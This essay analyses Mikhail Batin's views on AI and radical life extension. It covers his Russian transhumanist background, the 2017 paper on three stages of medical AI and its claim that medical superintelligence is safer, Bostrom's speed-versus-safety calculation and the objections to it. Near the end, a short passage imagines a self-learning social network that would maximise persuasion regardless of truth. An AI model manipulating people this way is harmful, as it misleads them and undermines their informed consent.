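# Mikhail Batin on artificial intelligence, superintelligence and radical life extension

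## Who Batin is and the Russian movement he comes from

Mikhail Batin is a Russian activist who campaigns against ageing and death. He founded the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow and co-founded Open Longevity, a nonprofit that he now leads from Los Angeles. His goal is radical life extension, which means lengthening human life far beyond today's maximum, with no fixed upper limit. Most of his work concerns the biology of ageing, fundraising and public opinion. He treats artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible means to very long life and, in the texts he wrote with the futurist Alexey Turchin, also as a danger.

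### From Kostroma to Los Angeles

Batin trained as a social worker and came to life extension through business and regional politics. He sat in the regional parliament (Duma) of Kostroma, north-east of Moscow, and headed its social policy committee. In *Mikhail Batin's Crusade Against Aging*, an interview he gave at the age of 50 to the longevity nonprofit Lifespan.io, he dates his interest in ageing to 1999, when he was running social projects. He says he realised that however well these projects went, the people they served would still grow frail, fall ill and die. At about the same time, he began to hear of research suggesting that science could eventually solve ageing.

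He treated this as a political problem from the start. In 2007 he created a Society for Life Extension, which held rallies, gathered petitions and eventually won the regional government's support. Lifespan.io's author profile, *Mikhail Batin*, dates the founding of the Science for Life Extension Foundation to 2008. It is unclear whether these were two organisations or one under two names. Batin also wrote a popular Russian blog, "Человечество+" (Humanity+), sat on the board of the Gerontological Society of the Russian Academy of Sciences and directed a centre for innovative technologies at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. So he had some standing among Russian scientists, though he is not a biologist or a computer scientist by training.

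Batin says that activists in Russia could still put pressure on officials by rallying voters under what he calls "mild authoritarianism", but that the authorities later crushed any genuine local initiative. He says he and Anastasia Egorova created Open Longevity in 2020, with the idea that no single country could solve ageing alone. However, *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension*, a 2017 paper by Batin, Turchin and colleagues, lists an Open Longevity website in its references, so the name is older and 2020 may mark a relaunch.

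The organisation's projects range from street campaigning to laboratory work. Its scientific projects include Open Genes, a database of genes linked to ageing, and an experiment in Istanbul in which a hired laboratory switched combinations of four genes on or off in flies. The experiment produced some preliminary results and then stopped for lack of money. Batin left Russia for good after the invasion of Ukraine. He calls the ideology of life extension "inherently anti-war" and says he argued against escalation on Russian television before the invasion. He chose California because he expects the cure for ageing to come from there.

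Nearly all of this comes from Batin himself or from an organisation that shares his cause. The best outside source is Anya Bernstein, a Harvard anthropologist who did a year and a half of fieldwork among Russian transhumanists and published a book about them, *The Future of Immortality*, in 2019.

### Fedorov's common cause

Russian cosmism, a tradition of thought begun by the librarian and philosopher Nikolai Fedorov in the nineteenth century, holds that defeating death is humanity's common task. In *Anya Bernstein*, Bernstein explained to Kuchinov that Fedorov's "common cause" was to bring people together to resurrect all the dead by their own efforts, without waiting for the Last Judgement. In Fedorov's view, death tears families apart, and the living must restore the broken kinship. Svetlana Semenova, who edited the first scholarly collections of his writings, refused to have her body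 frozen because she did not want to come back with only a chosen few.

Batin adopts Fedorov's emphasis on joint effort. He credits Fedorov with the idea that no one can overcome death alone, however talented, but that ordinary people can if they unite. He draws less on the theology. In the Lifespan.io interview he describes religion as a way of thinking that makes death seem normal, and he wonders whether Soviet atheism helped to produce so many researchers on ageing. His argument there concerns people now alive, more of whom will die of ageing than of anything else, and he says little about the dead.

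Batin seems to have picked up the Fedorovian vocabulary fairly late. Bernstein recalls arguing with him, about four years before she spoke to Kuchinov, over whether the movement needed the social sciences and humanities. Batin thought biology was enough. Then he "suddenly began speaking a Fedorovian language" and started to define transhumanism as a search for forms of cooperation. By that time he had been campaigning for most of a decade, so it would be a mistake to read his whole career as an application of Fedorov. When Lifespan.io's interviewer raised the futurism of the revolutionary years, Batin named as a forerunner Alexander Bogdanov, a Bolshevik physician who experimented with blood transfusion for rejuvenation.

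The same doubt applies to the movement as a whole. Krasnikov (2022), in *The Philosophy of Russian Cosmism*, notes that cosmism and present-day Russian transhumanism look very similar on the surface, and asks whether transhumanism really descends from cosmism. Resemblance alone does not prove that it does, but the two groups are in contact. Bernstein found that Fedorov's living followers and the transhumanists constantly argue with and denounce each other, partly because they have nobody else to talk to.

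### The transhumanists and their routes to long life

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including death. In Russia it took organised form in the early 2000s, when, as one participant told the news outlet ForkLog, a group of enthusiasts began holding regular seminars on life extension and invited scientists to discuss genetic engineering, nanotechnology and artificial organs. At one of these seminars, in 2006, the organisers realised that they wanted to be frozen themselves. This led to KrioRus, a Moscow cryonics company that keeps bodies or brains in liquid nitrogen in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Danila Medvedev, who chaired its board, was also a founder of the Russian Transhumanist Movement, the main organisation among Russian transhumanists. *Transhumanism as the social movement* (Cheremnykh and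 Gubanov, 2024) examines that movement's programme alongside those of foreign organisations such as the American cryonics provider Alcor, and takes up the argument that a global crisis of civilisation calls for a change in human nature, of which longer life is only one part.

The Russian movement differs politically from the American one. Many American transhumanists are libertarians, and American cryonics uses the language of investment and life insurance. Russian cryonicists told Bernstein that preservation should be a state programme open to everyone, and that they ran a company only because conditions forced them to. By 2017 Batin and especially Turchin were arguing that people could not achieve immortality under capitalism. They said competition between drug companies would amount to chasing grants and laundering money.

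People in this movement have placed their hopes in different technologies. Batin's own projects are biological and aim to keep the body, using medicine to repair it or slow its decay. The basic tool is the geroprotector, a drug or other treatment meant to slow ageing. Single treatments have done little for humans so far, so Batin is interested in combinations. This approach doesn't require a complete cure within a person's lifetime if medicine reaches what the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey called longevity escape velocity, the point at which it adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy per year. Roughly, a person with 20 years left uses up one of them each year. If medical progress adds 1.2 years in that time, the person ends the year with 20.2 years left, and the total keeps rising for as long as the pace holds. If progress adds only 0.8 years, the total falls to 19.8, so death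 is only delayed.

Dmitry Itskov, a Russian media entrepreneur, wanted to replace the body altogether. In February 2011 he founded the 2045 Initiative, which had a four-stage plan. The first stage, due between 2015 and 2020, was a humanoid robot, or "avatar", that a person would control through a brain–computer interface. By 2025 surgeons would move a living brain into such a machine. By about 2035 a dying person's personality would move into an artificial brain, and by 2045 people would have bodies made of light, like holograms. The third stage depends on brain emulation, a working computer model of a brain, and on mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer. The dates for the first two stages have passed without either result. The geneticist George Church objected early on that too many of the steps were unconnected for the plan to be a road map. Martine Rothblatt,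 the founder of the drug company United Therapeutics, thought the plan seemed no wilder than liver and kidney transplants had in the early 1960s.

These plans differ in what has to survive. Batin's biological approach preserves the living organism. Itskov's first stage leaves that organism as it is and gives the person a robot to control. His second keeps only the brain, and his third keeps only the pattern of the mind, which raises the question of whether a copy is the same person or a new one. Most Russian transhumanists insist that a particular, separate person must survive. When Pavel Luksha and Timur Shchukin, who had worked with Itskov, proposed a "NeuroNet" in which minds could merge into a collective consciousness, the transhumanists rejected it. The 2013 book by Batin and Turchin defines physical immortality as both the unlimited existence of a person and the fulfilment of that person's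 interests.

AI can help with either of these routes, for example by finding drug combinations or running the model of a brain. It can also be a separate route, because if engineers could build a machine far more capable than any scientist, they could leave ageing for it to solve. People would then work on making sure the machine would help, rather than on biology.

### The vocabulary of AI

Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as predicting a person's age from blood tests. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the 2013 book calls "universal AI", would be able to do any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human or all humans together. Friendly AI, a term from the literature on AI risk, is an AI whose goals remain good for people even as it improves itself. The difficulty is that an AI rewriting its own program might change its goals along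 with its abilities.

In the 2013 book, "strong AI" (сильный ИИ) means superintelligence, but elsewhere in Russian usage it often means only human-level AI. A forecast for "strong AI" can therefore refer to either.

### Turchin, and who wrote what

Alexey Turchin, born in 1973, specialises in both life extension and global risks, which are dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. *Structure of the global catastrophe* (Turchin, 2008) is a book about the risks of human extinction in this century. The Future of Humanity Institute, then Oxford's centre for research on such questions, listed it among its publications. According to *Alexey Turchin*, a short profile from the Arch Mission Foundation, he has worked at Batin's foundation since 2010. He became its vice-president, with Batin as president.

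Turchin also founded the project Digital Immortality Now. Digital immortality means recording data about a person so that a future AI could reconstruct them. Anyone can start recording today, but the reconstruction would need a very capable AI. Bernstein connects this kind of self-archiving with Fedorov, who imagined the museum as a community in which each person archives their own life and their ancestors' lives.

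Batin's interest in catastrophe was unusual among the Russian transhumanists. Bernstein told Kuchinov that her main criticism of them was that they took stability for granted. They assumed that there would be electricity, that servers would keep storing their digitised minds and that somebody would be there to top up the liquid nitrogen. They wanted first to avoid dying, and to think about the future afterwards. Batin does not fit that description well, because he had already written a book on human extinction.

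Turchin co-wrote both texts in which Batin discusses AI at length. The first is the Russian book *Futurology. XXI Century*, by Batin and Turchin, published in 2013 (dated 2012 in one catalogue). The second is a 2017 paper by Batin, Turchin, Sergey Markov, Alisa Zhila of IBM Watson and David Denkenberger of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Batin is named first on both, but this is weak evidence of who did the writing, because he also headed the foundation where Turchin worked. The paper's manuscript lists Turchin as the corresponding author, which hints that he had a leading role in preparing it.

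Batin may have written the passages on ageing and Turchin those on AI risk, but this is a guess. Their separate publications lend it some support. Batin had co-written a 2011 work on biomarkers of ageing, the measurable signs of how far a body has aged, and Turchin had written a book on extinction. But Denkenberger could have supplied the paper's passages on risk, and Batin and Turchin had shared an office for years, so they may well have arrived at their views together. Bernstein's memory of Batin saying that biology was enough does not help settle the question, because the quarrel was about the humanities, not AI.

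The claims in the book therefore belong to Batin and Turchin jointly, and those in the paper to all five authors. Batin put his name to both, so it is fair to hold him responsible for their claims, but this doesn't show that he came up with the ideas. Turchin's solo writings on AI are not a fair guide to Batin's opinions either. The evidence for Batin's individual views is what he has said and posted under his own name.

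## The 2017 paper: three stages of AI and the claim that medical AI is safer

Batin, Turchin and three co-authors set out a plan for using AI against ageing in *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension*, published in the computing journal Informatica in December 2017. The five authors wanted to know how people now alive could use AI at each stage of its development to survive until the next. They thought that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil had skipped the earlier stages and gone straight to a machine that can solve everything.

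The period matters more the longer it lasts. If AGI came within two decades, the authors reasoned, most people alive in 2017 could use it to live almost indefinitely, and slow research on geroprotectors would be obsolete before it produced results. If AGI came only towards the end of the century, most of them would die first unless ordinary medicine kept them alive long enough. The authors didn't think anyone could tell which would happen, so they planned for the slow case. They cited a poll in which AI researchers expected machines to master human language around 2026, a forecast that has held up well, and gave even odds that machines would beat humans at every task by 2062. A pessimistic forecast had narrow AI lasting until 2075.

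In their plan, narrow AI slows ageing by some years, AGI then continuously monitors and repairs the body, and superintelligence makes the biological body unnecessary. People would have to survive on today's medicine only until longevity escape velocity, not until superintelligence. The guest editors of *Superintelligence* (2017), the Informatica special issue that carried the paper, summarised the finding slightly inaccurately as medical superintelligence helping people to reach escape velocity. The authors hoped that people would reach it earlier, with narrow AI.

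### Narrow AI: drug combinations and ageing biomarkers

Curing a rare disease or late-stage cancer adds little to a population's life expectancy. According to the paper, heart disease, stroke, cancer, chronic lung disease and Alzheimer's disease together caused 59.9% of deaths in the United States. The risk of all these diseases rises steeply with age, so a treatment that slowed ageing would postpone them all.

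To show how much is at stake, the authors calculated how long people would live on average if everyone kept the yearly death risk of a ten-year-old American girl, 0.000084, for life. Their answer, 5,925 years, is a mistake. With a constant yearly risk, life expectancy is one divided by the risk, or about 11,900 years here. The error doesn't affect their point, because both numbers are far above the actual life expectancy they give, 81 years.

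Existing geroprotectors do far less than this. Most of those that work in mice lengthen life by 10–15%, and the authors guessed at around 5% in humans, or about four years on a life of 81. They hoped for more from combinations, because in a few mouse studies the effects had multiplied. But some drugs cancel each other out, and the number of possible combinations grows very fast. Since each drug is either included or not, 10 drugs at a single dose give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and 20 give more than a million. If each drug could be given at three doses, 10 drugs would also give more than a million. The authors recommended testing pairs first, which is manageable because 20 drugs make only 190 pairs, though testing pairs doesn't show how five drugs behave together. At the time, campaigners had failed to raise the money to test even one combination in mice.

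The authors took their solution from AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Go has too many positions to search them all, so AlphaGo uses a neural network trained on earlier games to pick out promising moves. A network trained on the properties of chemicals could likewise pick out promising mixtures, and laboratories would test only those. The analogy is good for the search but weaker for the scoring, because the winner of a Go game is known as soon as it ends, while measuring lifespan takes two or three years in mice and decades in people.

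This is why ageing biomarkers, which predict how long an organism has left to live, matter so much to the plan. Researchers often combine many of them into a single "biological age", and a model that estimates it is called an ageing clock. If a clock ran slower in people taking a drug, a trial could finish in a few years without waiting for the participants to die. A good biomarker should have a causal link to death and should reverse when ageing reverses. Grey hair is a poor biomarker because dyeing it doesn't change life expectancy. Blood pressure is a better one. The paper's examples of AI in this area were neural networks trained on blood tests labelled by age, and a network that the company Gero trained on movement data from wearable devices.

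However, a network that learns to guess age from blood learns what old blood looks like, and a drug might make blood look younger without extending life. To rule that out, researchers still have to follow people treated with at least the first few drugs until they fall ill or die, and the network can save time only after that.

The authors offered two fallbacks for people who die too soon anyway. Plan B is cryonics, with wearable devices that alert the cryonics company when death is approaching. Plan C is digital immortality.

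### How many people a few years would save

In the paper, the authors wrote that AI might help "millions or maybe even billions" of people to survive until immortality. Elsewhere they have said that narrow AI could add several years to life expectancy, which would let tens of millions more people live to see superintelligence.

They also credited Bostrom with showing that 100,000 lives are lost for each day of delay in reaching superintelligence. They cited *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which gives no such figure. The number is still a reasonable round figure for daily deaths from ageing. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day.

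If a treatment postpones every age-related death by one year, the people who would have died of ageing in the year before superintelligence arrives will still be alive when it does. That is up to 100,000 × 365, or 36.5 million people, minus those who die of something else. If the treatment reaches only a tenth of those who need it, the number falls to 3.65 million. At the same coverage, the four-year postponement implied by the authors' 5% guess would raise it to 14.6 million, so saving "tens of millions" would require either a somewhat better drug or wider coverage.

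The claim is therefore not extravagant, but it probably overstates the benefit in two ways. A 5% gain presumably requires taking the drug for much of a lifetime, so a person who starts at 75 would gain less. The sum also counts people as saved if they are alive on a certain date, but they are saved only if the superintelligence is friendly and its treatments reach them before their extra years run out.

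### Implants, new bodies and the Upgrade Net

At the second stage, Batin, Turchin and their co-authors expected everyone to have an artificial physician. It would read a person's biomarkers all day, adjust their drugs daily and order them for delivery, as routinely as antivirus software is updated. "Artificial scientists" would form hypotheses and run experiments in robotic laboratories. Household robots would record how patients fared, which could cut the cost of clinical trials.

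The equipment would then move inside the body. The authors imagined a "humoral interface" through which a computer could read information from the immune system and give it new instructions. Microscopic machines in the blood would first monitor for disease. Later versions would kill bacteria and cancer cells, then repair the damage of ageing, and eventually replace human cells altogether, though probably only once superintelligence existed.

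The paper also proposes a social plan, the "Upgrade Net". First, people who want to fight ageing join a patient organisation, where they share data, raise money, run trials and campaign. The authors cited Open Longevity here, so this part of the paper describes Batin's own work. Later, implants would connect the members' brains in a "neuroweb", with an AI firewall controlling what each person shares. The authors took the neuroweb from Pavel Luksha, whose proposal for merging minds most Russian transhumanists had rejected. They seem to have had that objection in mind when they added that people would keep as much autonomy over their memory and consciousness as they liked. The last step is to merge with AI. Computers could then back up the contents of a brain and restore them after an accident, which the authors regarded as practical immortality.

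They admitted that the third stage is unpredictable by definition, and they drew on other futurists to describe it. A single self-replicating robot, injected into the body, might replace its living cells within hours or weeks, perhaps sparing the neurons that produce experience. An ordinary computer could hold a mind if a mind is only information, but engineers would have to build a special machine if consciousness depends on a particular physical process. Superintelligence might also scan the roughly 250 people then in cryonic storage, and it might reconstruct everyone who ever lived by simulating the past. The authors don't mention Fedorov, but this last idea is his resurrection of the dead, with a computer doing the work he wanted humanity to do together.

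The stages are less closely linked than the scheme suggests. The authors compared two exponentials: by one measure AI was doubling in ability every year, while a person's risk of death doubles only every seven, so AI might outpace ageing. But doubling a score on a speech recognition test doesn't halve anyone's risk of dying. The best evidence against a smooth transition between stages comes from the paper itself. In 1979 a computer program was already better than doctors at making a diagnosis, yet nearly four decades later most medical systems still followed very simple rules. The authors blamed regulation, a lack of labelled data, and disputes between start-ups and hospitals over risk and insurance, not all of which smarter AI would remove.

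### Why medical AI might be safer

Batin, Turchin and their co-authors declared AI safety to be outside the scope of their work, but in the printed abstract they suggested that a superintelligence developed from medical AI "could be safer" than one developed from, say, military AI. In the abstract on the journal's website, they concluded that it is "intrinsically safer". The body of the paper supports only the weaker claim.

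They gave two reasons for thinking medical AI would be safer than military AI. The first is that medical AI exists to preserve human life and military AI generally exists to destroy it, so if an AI keeps its creators' values, the medical one should be less harmful. The second is that work on medical implants would speed up the joining of brains and computers, and superintelligence might then emerge as a network of people who improve themselves, with their values. They added that a system built from uploaded human minds might improve itself more slowly, because brains are complex and hard to understand, and that the network could act as a global police force against other dangerous AI.

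The first reason assumes what it needs to prove. AI safety researchers worry precisely that an AI may not keep its creators' values. A program that predicts age from blood tests is built to maximise a score, and the benevolence is that of the people who use it. Batin and his co-authors partly concede this when they discuss the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If the thesis holds without exception, a machine that becomes very good at medicine is no more likely to become kind. So they wrote only that medical AI may be safer if the thesis "has some exceptions", without naming any.

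The second reason is better because it describes a mechanism. If people are part of the system, their wishes have some direct influence on it. But it is unclear whose wishes would prevail, and a network able to police the whole planet would be dangerous in the hands of a faction. The reason also holds only if engineers connect brains to computers well before anyone builds a superintelligence without brains in it, and in the paper's fast scenario there might be no time for that.

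They also listed risks of medical AI. Medical research on the brain could lead to neuromorphic AI, which copies some of the brain's methods without copying a person, and which Bostrom considers dangerous. Medical AI might also be under less control than military AI and, like any AI, could undergo explosive self-improvement. For more detail on safety, they referred readers to a work by Turchin and David Denkenberger, another of the five authors. This fits the guess that Batin contributed less to this part.

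Denkenberger has since clarified that the comparison concerns where AGI comes from, and that AGI that grows out of narrow medical AI is likely to be safer than AGI that grows out of a military programme, another government agency, a private company or an open project. On this reading, the argument is advice about which path to take. The industry has so far taken a different one, as the most capable systems have come from private companies that build general-purpose models. Using such a model in a hospital doesn't give it a medical origin, so the argument gives little reassurance about existing systems.

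### The shortage of biological data

The hope that a very capable AI would quickly cure ageing rests partly on the success of language models, which critics say would be hard to repeat in biology. Language models learned from billions of examples of language itself. The equivalent for ageing would be detailed molecular records of very many bodies, of different ages and conditions, followed over time, rather than scientific papers about ageing. No such collection exists, and privacy law would make it hard to assemble. Feedback is also slow, because a treatment may take decades to show all its effects on a body, whereas a person can rate a chatbot's answer in seconds.

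Those who expect fast progress answer that a superintelligence would not be limited to existing data. It could run huge numbers of experiments on tissue in miniature laboratories, or on animals that have short lives or get sick quickly, such as roundworms and zebrafish. It might also simulate biology from the atoms up. The critics find simulation the least convincing idea, because bodies work on many scales at once, from molecules to organs and from tiny fractions of a second to decades.

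The 2017 paper contains evidence that supports the critics. Craig Venter's team had built a living cell with only 473 genes, but 149 of them were not fully understood. Biologists had known for decades how the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* connect, yet nobody had fully modelled its behaviour. These examples show that in 2017 biology was short of measurements as well as intelligence, though they do not set a limit on what AI can do. Batin and his co-authors knew this, so they wanted patients to share their health data, a cause Batin has continued to promote.

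AI methods for ageing research have advanced well beyond the handful of projects available to cite in 2017. *Deep learning and generative artificial intelligence in aging research*, a 2025 review, covers tools ranging from simple regression, used to find biomarkers and predict biological age, to deep networks that analyse several kinds of data together. Generative models can now produce synthetic data and help to build biomarkers and discover drugs. But synthetic data can't contain facts about ageing that nobody has measured, and a better ageing clock or a faster way of finding molecules is a step towards a geroprotector that works in people, which would still need long trials. Bostrom argued in 2026 that even AI systems close to AGI are unlikely to cut death rates quickly, since new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then spread around the world.

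### Whether longer life justifies haste

If superintelligence could end ageing, every year of delay would mean deaths that it could have prevented. The 2017 paper cites Bostrom for this point, but in 2003 he mostly argued for putting safety before speed. He calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts all possible future people, cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He made an exception for "person-affecting" views, which consider how actions affect actual people and do not count the loss of people who never come to exist. On those views, dying of old age while waiting is also a catastrophe, so one has to balance speed against safety.

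In 2026 Bostrom calculated that balance. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, and that if it succeeds, everyone will permanently have the death risk of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everybody, launching at once raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The threshold is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would drop to a third.

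The 97% is a break-even point, not a recommendation. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the danger over time, the best course is often to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He also says that the models alone are not enough to decide policy.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who writes on AI risk, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, and replaces people's actual preferences with a sum of healthy years. He thinks most people would turn down the chance to live to 1,000 if it meant even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030. His main complaint is that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anybody took such a gamble.

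Bostrom can answer the first point, since he openly limited his question to existing people and left future generations for later work. The point about consent is harder to answer. Bostrom compares the choice to a patient's decision to have a dangerous operation, but here a few developers would be deciding for everyone, including the young and healthy, who have more to gain from waiting.

Bostrom himself raises the complication that matters most for Batin's programme in this dispute. If it became clear that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years for AI to become safer. Waiting would mean about five years of deaths at today's rate and 45 years at a tenth of it, which is fewer deaths than in ten years at today's rate. So if narrow AI did what Batin and his co-authors hoped in 2017, it would keep people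 alive until superintelligence and also weaken their reason to hurry towards it. Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still decades away. Some advocates of longevity research also suggest that AI developers who expected to live for centuries would take fewer risks with everybody's lives. But success against ageing could also make developers more eager to defeat it completely, and so more willing to take risks.

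## Interviews and posts since 2021

Batin says very little about AI when he speaks alone. In two long interviews, he mentions it once, in a remark about dates, and otherwise talks about biology, money and politics.

He gave the first of these interviews to the Russian online magazine Republic, and Lifespan.io published it in English as *Building Support for the War Against Aging*. The translation is undated, but Batin describes a plan for an American health research agency with a possible budget of $6.5 billion as that year's news, so the interview is almost certainly from 2021.

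### First results by 2040–2045

When the interviewer asked when to expect a cure for old age, Batin said it would probably need a huge project, and he treated the arrival of billionaires in the field as a sign of progress towards one. He guessed that it would take ten years to create the project and ten more to get the first results on human life extension from its data. Counting from 2021, that gives 2041, and he put it at 2040–2045. He added that the possible emergence of "a strong AI" is forecast for the same dates.

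This is the interview's only direct mention of AI. Batin doesn't say whether he means human-level AI or, as in the 2013 book, superintelligence, and he draws no conclusion from the coincidence. A strong AI might analyse the megaproject's data or make the megaproject unnecessary, but Batin moves on at once, saying he would rather discuss a plan than predictions.

His answer is more modest than the question, since first results could mean a treatment that adds a few years. Elsewhere in the interview he warns that ageing may be as hard to solve as terraforming Mars, or even impossible. The schedule also depends on money, because the second decade can't begin until the megaproject exists. If it started only in 2036, his reasoning would put the first results in 2046. About two years after the interview, he was horrified to hear that a respected American programme for testing life-extending drugs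 was happy to receive another $500,000 or $1 million. He thought even $500 million would be too little.

AI has advanced so quickly that 2040–2045 now looks late for human-level AI, and some people expect far more capable systems within a decade. According to Life.ru's *Шансы пережить эпоху ИИ — меньше 50%?* (2026), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity in the next ten years at over 50% and has stopped saving for retirement. Soares is among the most pessimistic people in the field, but his estimate makes sense only if extremely capable AI arrives by about 2036.

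Forecasts for medicine have also become bolder. Kurzweil now thinks that humanity could reach longevity escape velocity by 2032, as Anastasia Ivannikova (2026) reported in *Победа над смертью*. His forecast differs from Batin's by more than the dates show, because escape velocity is a far more ambitious goal than the first results Batin expected a decade later. Faster AI is some reason to expect those results sooner, but treatments still have to go through trials in people. Batin expected strong AI and the first results at about the same time, but strong AI will probably arrive first.

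### Open data on human ageing

If that is right, the best reason to keep raising money for biology is that a very capable AI would need data. Batin's main scientific proposal in the Republic interview is to collect such data. He wants researchers to measure the transcriptome, the record of which genes are active in a tissue, for every human organ at different ages. He says that nobody has done this and that it would cost several hundred million dollars. He also wants databases of the molecular changes that come with age and of the effects and side effects of potential geroprotectors.

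All of this would be open, with no patents on the primary data. Batin thinks companies hold the field back by hiding results for commercial reasons, and that an open project could overtake the whole biotech industry. He says Sergei Korolyov, who led the Soviet space programme, would never have launched Gagarin if the flight had had to pay for itself. He advises investors to give 10% of their money to open, non-profit research, or better still 100%. But he admits that he could be wrong, and that businesses may be the ones to produce at least a weak cure.

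This collection could serve as training material for AI, though Batin doesn't describe it that way. It would help with the shortage of biological data, which *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives as a reason to doubt that superintelligence could quickly cure ageing. But nobody can take samples of the same person's brain at 30 and again at 70, so Batin's organ atlas would mostly compare different people. It would show which genes change in activity with age, but not which of those changes cause the damage. Batin knows about this gap and complains that there is little money for establishing cause and effect.

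He has also become more doubtful about evidence from mice. In 2017 he and his co-authors still expected drugs that work in mice to give humans some gain, though a smaller one. By 2021 he was saying that a 30% gain in mice does not carry over to humans, and that researchers should ask why the most important interventions of the past twenty years, such as the drug rapamycin, hadn't worked. An AI model trained on mouse results could therefore become very good at extending the lives of mice without being able to do the same for humans.

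In the interview, Batin discusses several tasks that the 2017 paper assigned to narrow AI, including ageing clocks, the analysis of data from health gadgets and the choice of drug combinations, but he doesn't mention AI in connection with any of them. He does suggest training some biological system to suppress ageing in the body, working blindly because nobody yet knows how to design a cocktail of drugs that prolongs life. He says that the biologist Michael Levin has suggested something similar, and he concedes that the idea is speculative.

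### Pressure first, results later

Batin plans to get the money through politics. He reasons that if a cure needs a major international project, politicians in, say, the European Union would have to expand Horizon, its research funding programme, and will do so only if citizens push them. He says there are no strong lobbyists for longevity anywhere, because nobody pays for such work and private money goes into start-ups.

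He explains the tactics more fully in *Mikhail Batin's Crusade Against Aging*, an interview that gives his age as 50 and so dates from between July 2022 and July 2023. He never mentions AI in it. He says funders demand results before they will pay, then dismiss the results because they come from animals, while human data costs vastly more. He proposes applying political pressure before there are results to show. He cites as his model Mary Lasker, who won recognition and funding for cancer research in the United States by campaigning for it first.

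Batin insists on talking about death, while many people in the field prefer the inoffensive term "healthy ageing". He argues that society already does all it can against other causes of death, so treating ageing as natural is inconsistent. He also thinks that an unrelenting minority always starts social change, and he compares his organisation to Greenpeace and to the animal rights group PETA, "but for humans". In his view, scientists can work quietly in their laboratories because activists are making noise outside. Once a month, volunteers in "Say Forever" T-shirts ask strangers how long they want to live and try to recruit them.

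Greenpeace is weak evidence for this theory because it is a radical group that became famous, and Batin doesn't mention the many that were forgotten. When the interviewer asked whether people might refuse to listen, Batin called it a good question. He wants to find out by testing different combinations of ways to change public opinion, as biologists test drugs. He dreams of "a self-learning social network" that would adapt itself and keep getting better at convincing people.

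This is the closest he comes to AI in the interview, and he may not mean AI. In 2021 he had used "collective intelligence" to describe a group of people, the Russian-speaking longevity circle on Facebook. If he does mean software, it would presumably show users different messages, measure how their attitudes changed and repeat whatever worked. Such a system would maximise persuasion, whether or not the messages were true. If it measured success by declarations of support, it might also produce many declarations but little money for research.

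### When doing nothing is wrong

In 2021 Batin suggested alarming experiments, such as keeping the head of a large mammal alive outside its body, as a step towards body transplants. When the interviewer asked whether they were ethical, Batin replied that if human life has absolute value, then "inaction, missed opportunities to prolong life, becomes the true evil". In the later interview he said that withholding money from the fight against ageing is a crime, though he was continuing the interviewer's joke about asking the public for "a gazillion dollars".

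His second argument is that the fight for life offers a low chance of an enormous gain, so it is worth joining if you value your life highly enough. If a campaign had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving you 1,000 extra years, it would be worth one extra year to you on average, which would justify a good deal of effort. If it failed, you would lose some time and money and die as you would have anyway.

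Batin does not apply either argument to AI, but someone else could. If superintelligence could cure ageing, slowing its development would be a missed opportunity to prolong life, and so an evil by his standard. But the premise that life has absolute value also counts against risking the lives people already have. What Batin calls fighting death includes fighting malaria, road accidents and hunger, so it would also include preventing deaths caused by AI. He also accepts caution in at least one case, human cloning, which he thinks nobody should attempt without being sure that the clone will be healthy. A comparable rule for superintelligence could delay it for a very long time.

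The argument from odds is even harder to apply to superintelligence, because a failed bet there could take decades of life from everyone, while a failed bet on biology leaves people roughly where they were. Whether Batin's principles favour speed or delay therefore depends on how likely AI is to kill people, which he doesn't estimate in either interview.

### Since ChatGPT

Batin seems to have said little in public about ChatGPT, AGI or the dangers of AI between 2023 and 2026, although he is active on Facebook and may have discussed them there. In about early 2023 his organisation, Open Longevity, said it hoped that an AI trained on quantum chemistry data could predict how a drug affects the whole body. Most small molecules act on many targets at once, which makes their overall effect hard to work out. Such predictions are a task for narrow AI, which the 2017 paper placed in the first of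 its three stages.

Turchin (2023), writing from Open Longevity in December, argued in *No Theory for Old Man* that ageing has no single cause because evolution gives the body's repair and defence systems about the same "warranty period". He reasoned that a system gains little advantage by outlasting the others, so they all wear out at around the same time, and fixing only one would add little. He therefore recommended either combinations of geroprotectors or tiny repair robots controlled by AI. Batin agrees that ageing has no simple solution, but the robots are Turchin's proposal.

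### The Russian press on living to 1,400

In November 2026 several Russian outlets reported that Bostrom thought AI might let people live for 1,200–1,400 years. Life.ru's *Учёный допустил увеличение продолжительности жизни до 1400 лет благодаря ИИ* (2026) took the story from Business Insider and included his condition that scientists must first find a way to stop biological ageing. Yashlavskiy (2026), in *Профессор заявил о возможности дожить до 1400 лет благодаря ИИ*, joked that some people might live much longer than they would like. Bostrom's calculation assumes an end to ageing and doesn't show that AI can bring it about, so the number isn't a prediction.

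Olga Ananyeva (2026) rounded up Russian reactions for the state news site Vesti in *Эксперты оценили заявление ученого, который верит в возможность жить тысячи лет*. The futurologist Sergey Moskalev agreed that AI could make biologists and doctors much more productive, but said that nobody can predict even the next ten years. Valeria Pride, a co-founder of the cryonics company KrioRus, expected lifespans to tend towards infinity once medicine can repair cells. So the movement Batin comes from still gets a hearing in the state media, though he does not appear in the article.

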